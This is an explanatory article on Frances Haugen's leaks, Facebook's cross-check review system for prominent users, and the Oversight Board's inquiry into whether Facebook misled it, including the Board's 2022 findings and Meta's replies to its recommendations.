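# Frances Haugen's Meeting with the Facebook Oversight Board in 2021

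## Who was Frances Haugen, and what were cross-check and the Oversight Board?

On 11 October 2021 the Oversight Board, which Facebook had created to review its decisions about posts, announced that it would meet Frances Haugen, a former employee who had leaked many of the company's internal documents. Some of those documents concerned cross-check (also written XCheck), a system that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other listed users extra review before Facebook enforced its rules. The Board had asked Facebook about the system earlier that year, and by October it was examining whether the company had answered fully. On 28 October the company renamed itself Meta.

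Haugen trained as an engineer, earned an MBA at Harvard and worked at Google and Yelp before Facebook hired her as a product manager in 2019. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, she wrote that she had joined because she thought Facebook could bring out the best in people. Her team, civic integrity, dealt with political disinformation and threats to elections. Facebook dissolved it in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election. During 2021 she secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal material. She said in the television interview transcribed in CBS News' *Whistleblower* that she wanted to get out enough that nobody could question whether it was real. She left in May. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. According to CBS News'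 *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, they alleged that Facebook had misled its investors. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the documents in September. Haugen stayed anonymous until 3 October, when she appeared on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and she testified in the Senate two days later.

### The Board in 2021

Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, proposed a court-like body for Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, approved the idea of the Board in November 2018. Zuckerberg likened it to a supreme court. Facebook published a charter in September 2019 and named the first 20 members in May 2020, half the 40 it had once planned. They included academics, former judges and human rights specialists, and they began taking cases on 22 October 2020.

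Facebook paid for all of this through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million, which it could not take back and which was supposed to last more than five years, or at most about $26 million a year. The trust owns the Delaware company through which the Board operates. Its trustees confirm new Board members, can remove them, and are responsible for safeguarding the Board's independent judgment. The Board's powers come from the charter and a set of bylaws, not from a statute.

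A case usually started with a user whose post Facebook had taken down. The user could go to the Board only after appealing inside the company and losing. From April 2021, users who wanted someone else's post removed could do the same. Facebook could also refer cases itself. A committee of five members chose which cases to hear. A panel of five then compared the post with Facebook's rules, the company's stated values and international human rights standards, and a majority of the whole Board had to approve the draft decision before publication. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records 1,152,181 cases submitted between October 2020 and December 2021, 47 of them by the company and the rest by users. The Board published 20 decisions in 2021, about one for every 58,000 submissions, and overturned Facebook in 14 of them.

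The Board's case decisions bound Facebook, which had to restore or remove the post in question within seven days. Its policy recommendations were advisory, and in 2021 Facebook had 30 days to respond publicly to each one and could decline it. The Board made 86 recommendations that year. It could also write a policy advisory opinion, a long, nonbinding report on a general policy that Facebook had asked about. A single ruling could contain both binding and advisory text. In its *Transparency Report for third quarter of 2021*, the Board defined a "policy advisory statement" as an addition to a decision covering matters "beyond the binding content decision". For example, the Board could order Facebook to restore a photograph but only advise it to change the rule or enforcement system that had led to the removal.

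The Board also reviewed posts, not the ranking of feeds. Much of Haugen's criticism was about engagement-based ranking, which orders the posts in a user's feed by the reactions, comments and shares that an algorithm predicts each one will get. In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", which Just Security, a law and policy site, describes as tied to likes, comments and reshares between users. For three years, the company's formula gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Facebook's researchers warned that posts drawing angry reactions were much more likely to be toxic or false. Platformer's *The Facebook whistleblower testifies* recounted Haugen's proposal to ban this kind of ranking by law. At the end of its first year, the Board was still talking to the company about hearing more appeals over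 groups and accounts.

### How cross-check treated a post

Facebook started cross-check in 2013. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, staff compiled lists of users and pages that they thought carried a higher risk if penalised by mistake. They based this on the type of user, the number of followers and the subject matter. Elected officials, journalists, human rights organisations and important business partners could qualify. Until September 2020, most employees could add to the lists.

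The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives the fullest account of what happened next. It describes the system as Meta ran it that year, after rebuilding much of it. By then an algorithm could also select posts by unlisted users for a second review, whereas the version in Haugen's documents selected posts only by who had posted them. For listed users, though, the opinion is still the best available guide to how their posts moved through review.

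When an ordinary user posts something that breaks Facebook's rules, such as harassment, the company's software may detect it or another user may report it. If the software or a human reviewer decides that it breaks a rule, the company deletes it or covers it with a warning screen. The user may also get a strike, and strikes add up to longer bans on posting and eventually to the loss of the account. The reviewers who handle most posts cannot apply all of the company's exceptions. For example, only specialised teams can grant the newsworthiness allowance, which lets a rule-breaking post stay up because the public has an interest in seeing it. An ordinary user's post was unlikely to reach those teams.

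Now suppose that a listed user posts the same thing, and that the software or a reviewer flags it in the same way. The sequence is then:

1. Software checks whether the company has exempted that account from that particular rule. If it has, nothing further happens and the post stays up.
2. If there is no exemption, the software checks the list. It finds the account there, so the company holds off enforcement and puts the post in a queue. Other users can still see it, like it and share it.
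3. A regional team with knowledge of the language and country reads the post. If the team thinks it breaks no rule, the matter ends there. If the team thinks it does, the post still stays up and goes to a higher level.
4. The "Early Response Team" reads it. This team can apply the exceptions, and it is the first that can order the post's removal.
5. For a borderline or risky case, the team can bring in the company's policy, legal and communications staff, and on rare occasions its senior leadership.

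Counting the original flag, a post could go through five reviews before anyone acted on it. A single finding of "no violation" at any level settled the matter in the user's favour, while a finding of "violation" by the regional team only moved the post up to the next group of reviewers. In 2021, listed users also got 24 hours to edit or delete an offending post and so avoid a penalty, according to the Journal's reporting, which the Board's opinion cites.

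Whitelisting (step 1) cancels enforcement, whereas the extra review in steps 2 to 5 delays it. The company called its exemptions "technical corrections" and told the Board that they were not part of cross-check. Each one covered a single account and a single type of violation, mostly spam or impersonation, and in early 2022 the company was applying about a thousand a day. Meta conceded that its earlier practice had been looser. Different teams had given the same account different exemptions without any central control, so some accounts escaped many kinds of enforcement. Meta described this as inadvertent.

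In practice, extra review could amount to an exemption, because a post that nobody reviewed was as safe as an exempt one. According to an internal report quoted in one of Haugen's SEC complaints, the company reviewed less than 10 percent of cross-checked content in 2020, CBS News reported.

### What the Journal reported

The Wall Street Journal published its story on cross-check on 13 September 2021, the first in its Facebook Files series. It reported that the system covered at least 5.8 million users by 2020. The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users* summarised the main findings, that Facebook had whitelisted some of these people, making them immune from enforcement, and that most of the content the system flagged got no later review. An internal Facebook review in 2019 had called the practice "not publicly defensible" and a "breach of trust". The reviewers wrote, "We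 are not actually doing what we say we do publicly," and warned of legal risk to the company and harm to its users.

The story's best-known example was the Brazilian footballer Neymar. The Journal reported that in 2019 he posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. The video stayed up for more than a day, and an internal review counted 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Neymar kept his account. Meta later told the Board that a backlog had delayed the review. Jeff Horwitz, one of the Journal's reporters, said in a radio interview, Connecticut Public's *'The Wall Street Journal' Takes A Deep Dive Into The Facebook Files* (2021), that Facebook built a separate process for users it considered VIPs because its normal one was not reliable enough for them.

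The figure of 5.8 million is roughly one in 500 of Facebook's nearly three billion users. According to Just Security's summary, Haugen's SEC complaint gave a figure of nearly a million "entities", which include pages and groups as well as personal accounts. Meta put the number of users and entities entitled to list-based review at about 660,000 on 16 October 2021. The three figures have different dates and may not count the same thing, so they don't show whether Facebook had cut its lists, or by how much.

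### The company's reason

Facebook said the system existed to stop it from wrongly removing prominent posts. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, replied to the Journal on Twitter that Facebook had disclosed a "second layer of review" in 2018. "There aren't two systems of justice; it's an attempted safeguard against mistakes," he wrote, in a thread quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook denies having '2 systems of justice' for users*. Two weeks later Nick Clegg, who ran Facebook's global affairs, made the same case at greater length in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021). His examples were activists drawing attention to violence, journalists reporting from war zones, and pages with so many followers that an error would affect many people.

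The worry about mistakes was justified. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day, and the Board calculated that even 99 percent accuracy would leave a million errors daily. The company also admitted that its original decision was wrong in 51 of the 130 cases the Board had shortlisted by the end of 2021. Board members had picked these cases from disputed posts, so the proportion is a poor guide to the error rate across the platform, but it does show that wrongful removals were common enough to find.

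This is a good argument for giving some posts a second look, but a much weaker one for whitelisting, where nobody takes a second look, or for a queue in which reviewers reached fewer than one post in ten. Stone told the Journal that Facebook was phasing out whitelisting, and complained that much of the leaked material was out of date. By its own account, the company also had commercial motives. Meta lists high-value advertisers among those eligible for extra review, in part "to protect revenue", and describes the system as important for managing relations with business partners.

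Haugen's complaint to the SEC about cross-check concerned repeated statements by Zuckerberg and others that Facebook applied its policies consistently and removed violating content "regardless of who posted it".

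## Did Facebook mislead the Board about cross-check?

In October 2021, Haugen and the Oversight Board both criticized what Facebook had told the Board. On 11 October, Haugen accepted the Board's invitation in a Twitter post, reproduced in The Hill's *Facebook whistleblower to brief company’s Oversight Board on allegations* (2021), and wrote that "Facebook has lied to the board repeatedly." On 21 October, the Board published a special report on cross-check as part of its *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*. It concluded that the Facebook team responsible for giving it information had "not been fully forthcoming". The team had sometimes left out relevant facts and sometimes given incomplete answers.

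The public evidence supports the Board's charge. It also shows that a few of Facebook's statements to the Board were wrong as well as incomplete. But there is little evidence of what Facebook's staff knew when they answered the Board, so it is hard to say whether they lied.

Haugen's post did not specify what Facebook had lied about. The next day, Smith (2021) connected her words to cross-check in an article for The Independent, *Facebook ‘repeatedly lied’ to Oversight Board about secret VIP list*. In its 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board cited that article for the claim that Facebook had lied about cross-check during the case on Donald Trump's suspension, although the article does not mention Trump. The accusation therefore became more specific as other people repeated it. Cross-check is still the obvious issue on which to test her accusation, because Haugen had leaked the documents on the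 system and the Wall Street Journal had already reported that Facebook misled the Board about it, though she may also have had other matters in mind.

### The Trump case

Facebook suspended Trump's accounts indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Two weeks later, Clegg (2021) announced in *Referring Former President Trump’s Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board* that the company was referring the suspension to the Board. It asked whether it had been right to suspend Trump and invited recommendations on suspending political leaders in general. Neither the referral nor the first case materials mentioned cross-check, a system of extra review for prominent accounts. The system was plainly relevant to a question about disciplining politicians, and the Board later called the omission "not acceptable".

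The Board learned about cross-check after it sent Facebook 46 questions, including whether Trump's page or account had gone through ordinary content moderation. According to the Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), Facebook replied that it used cross-check on certain prominent accounts to reduce mistakes in enforcing its rules. When one of these accounts posted something that appeared to break the rules, Facebook sent the post for additional internal review before making a decision. The company also disclosed that reviewers or software had marked 20 of Trump's posts as violations before Facebook cleared them. The decision does not give the number of these posts that went through cross-check.

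Facebook had described cross-check publicly in 2018 and brought it up when the Board asked a question that called for it, so the original omission was probably not an attempt to hide the system's existence. But Facebook's answer would lead readers to conclude that flagged posts from listed accounts got a careful second look. In 2020, by Facebook's own internal count, more than nine in ten such posts were not reviewed at all. The Board wrote in October 2021 that Facebook "failed to explain that some percentage of this content is not reviewed" and stays up. This was the most misleading omission, because it made a system that often suspended enforcement seem only to make enforcement more accurate.

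Facebook's answer also linked to the 2018 post, which the company had written in response to an earlier leak. By 2021 some of its own staff had reason to distrust the post's description of cross-check. The 2019 internal review, which described the company as "not actually doing what we say we do publicly", was about that system. The quotation doesn't single out the 2018 post, but it covers Facebook's public account of cross-check, and Facebook had referred the Board to the post for that account. It linked to the post again in June 2021.

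In the Trump case, Facebook falsely told the Board that it "has never applied the newsworthiness allowance" to Trump's posts. Facebook (2021) corrected this in June, when it published its replies to the Board's recommendations. In August 2019 it had used the allowance for a video of a New Hampshire rally at which Trump mocked a man's weight. The remark broke the rule on bullying, but Facebook left the video up because the remark was a small part of a long speech that news outlets were sharing widely. Staff found the exception while compiling figures on past allowances. The false statement had nothing to do with cross-check, and it was probably a mistake rather than a deliberate deception, since Facebook found and published the error itself. But it shows that Facebook could give the Board a categorical answer without checking thoroughly.

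### "The small number of decisions"

The Board upheld Trump's suspension on 5 May but rejected its indefinite length. It was already uneasy about cross-check and warned that "different processes may lead to different substantive outcomes". It therefore recommended that Facebook explain how it chose accounts for the system and publish error rates for cross-check alongside those for ordinary moderation.

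Facebook labelled its response to the Board's request for an explanation "implementing fully" and pointed to a new page on its website. The page described additional reviews for "high-visibility content", as if the system selected posts by their reach, and gave no criteria for putting an account on the list. Just Security called this answer boilerplate. In October, the Board found "no meaningful transparency" on the criteria, which were the central part of its recommendation. But Facebook hadn't concealed that identity mattered, since it wrote elsewhere in the same set of replies that cross-check covered content from "certain Pages or Profiles". The answer was evasive and the label overstated what Facebook had done, but the Board could see this by reading the response.

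Facebook refused to publish error rates. It said that tracking them was "not feasible", that it had no systems for making the comparison, and that its accuracy checks were not designed for "the small number of decisions made through the cross check process". The Journal's case that Facebook had misled the Board centred on the last phrase, because the Journal had found that the system included at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

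The two figures measure different things. Facebook later told the Board that it completed fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day on average. That is at most one in 10,000 of the 100 million daily enforcement attempts that Meta reported afterwards, so the phrase "small number" can be defended as literally true. The Board also acknowledged that it had never directly asked how big the system was. But 10,000 reviews a day comes to more than 3.5 million a year, and the number of decisions doesn't show how many accounts were protected. The number was low partly because reviewers had been skipping most posts in the queue. A reader who took "small number" to mean a small programme would have been badly wrong, and Facebook gave the Board nothing to correct that impression.

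In September, Facebook conceded to the Board that it should not have used the phrase. It said the wording had seemed natural to teams handling millions of decisions a day but could come across as misleading. It then made the same argument better in Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021), its formal request for the Board's advice on cross-check. In a footnote, it described several thousand reviews a day as a "small proportion" of the millions of posts it acted on. The request also gave the number of listed users and entities, about 550,000 on 1 October. The original sentence still appears, without a correction beside it, in Meta's *Case on former President Trump’s suspension from Facebook* (2023), the company's web version of its replies.

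The claim about feasibility is harder to judge. Facebook probably did lack a system for comparing error rates, since the Board found in 2022 that Meta still had not shown that it tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate. But a company with 40,000 people working on safety and security could easily have made a rough comparison by having experts re-judge a random sample of a few hundred cross-check decisions and a similar sample of ordinary ones. Facebook also had some relevant internal research. When the Board raised the Journal's figures, the company replied that they came from an analysis of anecdotal cases and fell short of its usual standard for publication. Board members answered that it could at least have mentioned the research in June and shared some results. The best reading is that Facebook openly refused the request and gave an incomplete reason for refusing.

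A case the Board decided in September 2021 shows why a comparison of error rates would have been useful. A verified Al Jazeera page had posted news about a group covered by Facebook's rules on dangerous organisations. The page was on cross-check and benefited from an exception for reporting. A user in Egypt who was not on cross-check shared the same post, and Facebook took it down, although its rules also allowed neutral discussion. One case can't show how often this happened, but error rates could have.

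### The denial of whitelisting

The Board's four co-chairs responded to the Journal's story on 21 September with a statement, *To Treat Users Fairly, Facebook Must Commit to Transparency*. They said they were looking into whether Facebook had been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, including whitelisting. They expected a briefing from Facebook within days and promised to publish what they learned from it. Facebook gave the briefing the next day.

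Facebook conceded that "small number" was a poor choice of words and said that its reviewers were now reaching 84 percent of the flagged posts from accounts in the system. Board members thought the remaining backlog was too large. They also asked about whitelisting, which Facebook defined as exempting accounts or pages from enforcement of its rules. The company denied doing this, saying that it had one set of rules for everyone and did not apply them more leniently to accounts on cross-check.

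This is hard to reconcile with Facebook's other statements. Stone, its spokesman, had just told the Journal that the company was phasing whitelisting out. In its October request to the Board, Facebook also acknowledged that staff had sometimes used the cross-check lists to intervene in other enforcement systems, which the company called "allow-listing" internally. It wrote that it had been "reviewing and adjusting" the practice. It also confirmed that it used to give certain users 12 to 48 hours to delete an offending post to avoid a strike, unless the violation was severe. It ended this arrangement in May 2021 over "equity and legitimacy concerns". When Facebook explained cross-check to the Board a month later, it did not mention that the arrangement had existed.

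In June 2021, Facebook assured the Board that it removed violating content "no matter who posts it" and that there was "only one exception", the newsworthiness allowance. This was true of the written rules but not of the company's practice, because some accounts had exemptions from enforcement and many flagged posts stayed up without anyone reviewing them. Facebook's defenders can point out that allow-listing was technically separate from cross-check, and that exempted accounts were still supposed to obey the same rules. That distinction supports Facebook's statement in the Trump case that "Cross check does not exempt any account or content" from its standards, but it does much less to defend the June assurance. On the public record, the June assurance and the September denial are the closest Facebook came to telling the Board something plainly false about cross-check.

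### Questions Facebook refused to answer

Facebook also withheld information openly. In the Trump case, it answered 37 of the Board's 46 questions, partly answered two and declined seven. The questions it did not fully answer included how the News Feed and other features affected the visibility of Trump's posts, whether Facebook had studied, or planned to study, the role of those design choices in the events of 6 January, and whether politicians or their staff had contacted the company about the suspension. Facebook variously said that the Board did not reasonably need the information, that providing it was not technically feasible, that lawyer-client privilege covered it, or that legal, privacy or safety concerns prevented disclosure.

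The Board wrote that without these answers about design it could not easily judge whether milder measures, taken earlier, might have been enough to protect people. Given Haugen's complaints about engagement-based ranking, the missing answers about the News Feed may have mattered more than anything Facebook left out about cross-check. But Facebook's refusals did not deceive the Board, which knew what was missing and could list it in its published decision. It could not do the same for the unreviewed posts that Facebook had never mentioned.

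By the end of June 2021, the Board had sent Facebook 156 questions in the cases it had decided, and Facebook had declined 14 outright. Half of those refusals came in the Trump case. Facebook's response rate later improved, and the Board reported that the company answered 94 percent of its questions in the last quarter of the year.

### Facebook's reply, and the question of intent

Facebook barely engaged with Haugen's accusation. It declined to comment for CBS News' *Whistleblower Frances Haugen to meet with Facebook Oversight Board* (2021), though it had said earlier that she mischaracterised its work. Smith got no response in time for publication, and quoted an earlier statement that Haugen "had no direct reports" and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. Her rank matters little here because most of the evidence comes from Facebook's own letters and internal reports,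 not from her memory of such meetings.

Facebook did not contest the Board's finding. A spokesperson called the Board's work "impactful" and said that this was why the company had asked for advice on cross-check, Euronews (2021) reported. The company also promised clearer explanations, according to The Week's *Facebook Oversight Board says the company must 'urgently improve' its transparency*. Facebook's most developed defence came before either accusation, on 28 September, when Clegg announced the request for advice. He wrote that Facebook was "proactively" seeking the Board's input and had already carried out one of the Board's recommendations by describing cross-check on its website. "Proactively" overstates Facebook's initiative, because Board members had urged the company six days earlier to involve them more closely. The Board also soon found the website description inadequate.

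Facebook agreed to hand over the documents the Journal's story was based on, except any protected by attorney-client privilege. It also promised to give the Board wider context in future cases.

There are grounds to suspect that Facebook misled the Board deliberately. The errors and omissions all made its treatment of famous users look more equal than it was. Some employees had known since 2019 that the public account was wrong, yet the company was still giving it to the Board two years later. But Facebook is very large, and the people who answered the Board may not have been the people who wrote the 2019 review. Staff who relied on the company's official description of cross-check could have passed on a false picture in good faith. An email or draft answer showing that the team knew about the unreviewed posts and chose to leave them out would settle the matter in Haugen's favour, but the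 Board's October report cites no such evidence and does not accuse anyone of lying.

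## What did Haugen ask the Board to examine, and what did its inquiry find?

The Board invited Haugen because of what it called her "serious claims" about Facebook. In its October announcement, it said its members wanted to hear about her experiences and gather information that would help them press the company for more transparency. It expected to meet her "over the coming weeks". Haugen said she would brief the Board on what she had learned while working at Facebook, The Hill reported.

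The meeting had not yet happened on 25 October, when the chairman of a British parliamentary committee mentioned it to Haugen. The Oversight Board's *Q4 2021 transparency report*, which covers October to December, records no meeting with her, though it consists mostly of statistics. The omission from the 2021 annual report is more surprising, because that report spends two pages on the cross-check affair and reprints most of the invitation, but includes nothing about what Haugen said or when. Its timeline of the year's main events also leaves the meeting out. The cross-check opinion of December 2022 describes the evidence the Board gathered without mentioning a briefing from her. None of this shows that the meeting didn't happen, since the Board may have had good reasons to keep it private. But these documents confirm neither its date nor its contents, and Haugen may have told the Board things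 that she did not say in public.

### What Haugen wanted the Board to demand

Haugen discussed the Board in testimony to the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill in London on 25 October, two weeks after she accepted the Board's invitation (*Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). The committee's chairman, Damian Collins, pointed out that the Board did not have the kind of information she had leaked, and asked whether it should insist on getting it or disband.

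Haugen rejected the choice. She called this "a defining moment" for the Board and hoped that it would demand a more transparent relationship with Facebook. She said it should ask why Facebook had been able to lie to it and what had made that possible. If the company could actively mislead the Board, she said, she did not know what the Board was for. She wanted the Board to examine its own dependence on Facebook as well as the company's conduct, but she did not say which documents or powers it should ask for.

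Haugen was more specific when she told the committee what Facebook should have to disclose. She was talking to lawmakers about regulation, not advising the Board, but her answers give some idea of what she meant by transparency. In one answer, she discussed Facebook's statistic that its software found 97 percent of the hate speech the company removed. She explained that the figure left out the hate speech Facebook never removed. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages, software catches 39 of them, and Facebook removes one more after a user reports it. The software has then found 97.5 percent of what Facebook removed, but 960 messages are still up. Haugen said Facebook actually caught about 3 to 5 percent of hate speech.

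She wanted figures that would expose this sort of gap. She said Facebook should publish which safety systems it ran in which languages, because most languages other than English got only a fraction of the protection. It should also break its data down by groups of users with similar interests, since averages hid the people who saw the most harmful material. She said 4 percent of such groups in the United States were getting 80 percent of the misinformation. She also wanted Facebook to release samples of posts with the scores its software had given them, so that outsiders could look for errors. In one language, which she believed was an Arabic dialect, the software had labelled 76 percent of counterterrorism content as terrorism.

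Haugen said Facebook had promised a second check through cross-check but would not pay for enough people to do it, so "they just let people through". She suggested making the company publish its internal research after a year's delay, so that outsiders would at least know such systems existed.

### How the inquiry worked

Facebook requested the inquiry on 28 September 2021, nearly two weeks before the Board announced Haugen's invitation, so her briefing can't have caused it. Her leak led to the inquiry indirectly, by prompting the Board to demand an explanation. The Board accepted the request on 21 October. It planned to consult academics, researchers and former employees who had become whistleblowers, according to The Verge Today's *Facebook oversight board cross check moderation transparency report* (2021). Haugen may therefore have contributed to the inquiry, but the Board did not attribute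 any of its findings to a conversation with her.

Facebook asked the Board how to balance fair enforcement against the need for flexibility, how to govern its list-based reviews while "retaining business flexibility", and what criteria it should use to decide who got onto the lists. In all three questions, Facebook assumed that the lists would continue.

The Board worked on its answer for about 14 months. It received 87 public comments, held four regional workshops and sent Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully and 11 partly, and did not answer the other five. Some replies took months. Meta fully answered 78 percent of the questions, slightly less than in the Trump case, even though the Board had publicly rebuked the company since then and the company had asked for this advice. The share of questions it refused to answer fell from 15 percent to 7 percent.

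The most important information Meta withheld was the list of accounts and pages in its cross-check programme. The Oversight Board said in its opinion that it had asked for the list repeatedly, and that Meta replied that disclosing it would break its legal duties on privacy. The Board had legal advice that Meta could have disclosed much more with suitable precautions. After almost five months, Meta sent a version without names, which gave the type of each account or page, its country and language if the user had chosen them, and whether Meta classed it as "civic" or a "partner". These labels were too broad to be much use, since "civic" covered both government bodies and candidates for office, and "partner" covered both news organisations and celebrities. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts, the Board learned little more than that they existed. It could not check, for example, whether journalists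 and dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the officials they wrote about.

### What the Board found

Clegg had given examples of people whom cross-check protected, and Meta added users who reposted hate speech to condemn it and women who shared pictures of breastfeeding. The Board took these examples seriously because it had dealt with similar moderation mistakes in its own cases, but it concluded that business interests had done more to shape the system than concern for such users had.

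The best evidence was how Meta set a user's level of protection, which depended partly on how senior an executive would have to get involved if the company removed the user's post by mistake. If the mistake would reach the chief executive or chief operating officer, the user got an "extremely high severity" tag. Meta had a team responsible for enrolling all eligible government officials and bodies, but no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists or human rights defenders in a country should be on the list.

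The geography of the lists also suggested that they served Meta's business interests. The United States and Canada had 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users, but 20 percent of the entries on the lists and 42 percent of the posts that went through list-based review. Average revenue per person there was about three times the European figure and 12 times that of Asia-Pacific. This is weaker evidence than the tags, because Meta's staff may have found it easier to identify important accounts in the countries they knew best. The Board inferred the purpose of the lists from the rules for compiling them, and could not check that inference against the names because Meta did not show it the lists. It wrote that the system "appears" to serve business concerns more directly than vulnerable voices.

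Flagged posts by listed users stayed up for more than five days on average before a final decision. The average was about 12 days in the United States and about 17 in Afghanistan and Syria, and one post stayed in the queue for 222 days. Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so removing one after five days does little to limit its audience. The share of posts in the queue that turned out to break the rules ranged over time from 10 percent to as much as 70 percent.

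Meta said that the posts that waited longest were those it had ranked as less harmful. That is a sensible way to run a queue, but it did not work for Neymar's video, which the Board thought should have gone to the front. When the Board asked how Meta had punished him, the company eventually disclosed that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account. Meta later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook, but the Board had no evidence that the deal and the penalty were connected. Still, the case gave the Board reason to suspect that listed users got lighter as well as slower penalties. Meta said it had no statistically significant data that could settle the matter.

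The same shortage of reviewers hurt ordinary users more. If Meta's algorithm selected one of their posts for a second review and nobody reviewed it within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. A listed user's post, however, stayed up until someone reviewed it. Reviewers had to handle listed users' posts first, so the posts that missed the deadline were those the algorithm had selected. Reviewers cleared 70 to 80 percent of the selected posts they did read, which suggests that Meta was removing many harmless posts for lack of staff.

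The Board also said Meta's repeated assurance that the same policies applied to everyone was "misleading". Only about 0.01 percent of the content Meta flagged was going through cross-check to reviewers who could apply all of those policies, including the exceptions.

Finally, Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether the extra reviews made decisions more accurate. Its main measure was the "overturn rate", the share of flagged posts that cross-check reviewers cleared, and it regarded a high rate as a sign that the system was working. But this rate only measures how often the second decision differed from the first, not which one was right. Suppose reviewers clear 60 of 100 flagged posts, 50 because they are harmless and ten because the people who posted them are important. The ten bad decisions raise the overturn rate from 50 to 60 percent, so favouritism makes the system look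 more accurate.

### What the Board recommended, and Meta's reply

The Board recommended changing cross-check rather than scrapping it. It accepted that a company moderating on this scale needs some way to catch serious mistakes and may protect some users for commercial reasons. But it wanted Meta to put human rights first, give business partners a separate queue, and stop protecting commercial users who often broke the rules.

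In March 2023 Meta replied to each of the 32 recommendations. It said that it would implement 11 fully and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five. The labels say less than the promises beneath them, which Meta set out in its response. These are some of the most important:

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer | What Meta promised |
|---|---|---|
| Separate users protected for human rights reasons from those protected for business reasons | In part | To do so where possible, since some users fit both groups |
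| Publish clear criteria for getting onto the lists | In part | Fuller descriptions of the categories, but not the specific criteria |
| Stop leaving up posts that look severely harmful while they await review | Fully | To go on removing some of the worst and explore other options |
| Run cross-check without a backlog | Fully | To eliminate the existing backlog for listed users |
| Let users appeal to the Board over all eligible content | Fully | Appeals in the EU, UK and India by the end of 2023, and a system for other countries |
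| Give outside researchers access to unpublished data | Fully | To "evaluate possible solutions" |
| Publicly mark the accounts of listed politicians, state bodies, businesses and media | Declined | Nothing |
| Report how many views rule-breaking posts gained while awaiting review | Declined | An annual report on cross-check, with its contents still undecided |

The commitments on the backlog and on appeals were substantial. In May and June 2022, an average of 35 percent of the content in cross-check could not go to the Board, so the change to appeals would let the Board hear disputes about some of the most widely seen posts on the platforms. The promise to researchers was much weaker, because Meta listed it as "implementing fully" but had only agreed to look into the idea.

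Meta responded that it "already" removed the most severely harmful posts while they awaited review. But three months earlier the Board, relying on Meta's own description of the system, had written that posts stayed up throughout the review. Either Meta had recently changed its practice or the Board had again received an incomplete account.

Meta refused to mark listed accounts because it thought this would attract hackers and people trying to exploit the system. The Board had considered this danger, and had proposed extra security for the accounts and exempted human rights defenders and other people at risk. Meta's objection is somewhat persuasive for a small news outlet, but much less so for a head of state or a global brand, because most users would already assume those accounts were listed.

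Meta also declined to require a second employee to approve additions to the lists, saying this would take staff away from urgent work. It offered training, yearly audits and quality checks instead. It counted these measures as implementing the recommendation "in part", although the recommendation's purpose was to require a second employee's approval.

Meta promised to report its progress in quarterly updates and to have senior staff brief the Board twice a year. Its page about the opinion, updated in October 2024, lists the original promises but doesn't show which ones Meta has kept. The only later change listed there is that Meta renamed list-based review "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review" in April 2024.

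The promises were not proof of results. When the Board assessed its 86 recommendations from 2021, it could confirm that Meta had carried out 14. Meta had reported progress on another 42. It said that it had implemented 21 more, or was already doing what they asked, but it did not publish enough for the Board to verify this. It had declined, reframed or left out the remaining nine. This was an early count, and the Board expected the number of confirmed changes to rise.

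### How this compares with Haugen's requests

Several of the Board's findings match what Haugen said in London. She blamed cross-check's failures on a refusal to hire enough reviewers, and the Board found that Meta kept selecting more content than its reviewers could handle. She also warned that Facebook neglected languages other than English, and the Board found that the team with the power to remove listed users' posts relied on translations and on notes from regional staff. But the Board could have learned all of this from Meta's answers, so the overlap is not evidence that the findings came from her briefing. The Board understood, however, that Meta had introduced second reviews for ordinary users' posts partly in response to criticism, including "the Haugen revelations".

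The opinion also disclosed much that Facebook had never made public, including the waiting times and overturn rates. Haugen had asked for figures showing who was exposed to harm, and the recommendation to publish view counts for rule-breaking posts came closest to that. Meta declined it, pointing to its published estimate of how common rule-breaking content was across the whole platform. A few celebrity posts would barely affect that estimate, even if tens of millions of people saw them. Meta was able to count the views of such posts, as it had done for Neymar's video.

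The Board did not take up engagement-based ranking, Haugen's main concern, because Meta had asked only about cross-check. It also barely addressed her question about why Facebook had been able to mislead it. The Board acknowledged that the inquiry arose because the company withheld key information in the Trump case, but it did not investigate who had withheld it or why. It wrote that cross-check needed external audits, by the Board or another outside body. However, none of its 32 numbered recommendations asked for one, so Meta did not have to address the idea in its point-by-point reply. The twice-yearly briefings gave the Board a regular chance to question senior staff, but it had no independent way to check their answers.

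## Can a board funded by the company hold it to account?

Haugen wanted the law to provide a way to check the company's claims, which the Board lacked. Shortly before she discussed the Board with the Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, she said that legislators should make Facebook assess the risks of its products, and should set a standard for the assessments because "Facebook will give you a bad one if it can." Under her proposal, the company would then have to publish its plans for reducing those risks, with data that outsiders could use to judge whether the plans worked. She compared this to the rules for medicines, which put the burden on the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe.

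Haugen blamed incentives more than bad character. When an MP asked whether Facebook was evil, she replied that it was full of conscientious people whose bad incentives had led them to act badly. Staff who ignored problems tended to be promoted over those who raised alarms. Zuckerberg alone controlled the company, and she expected it to keep putting its shareholders ahead of the public until somebody brought in "a counterweight". If she was right, more principled advisers would not have changed much, because advice doesn't alter what the company earns from a decision.

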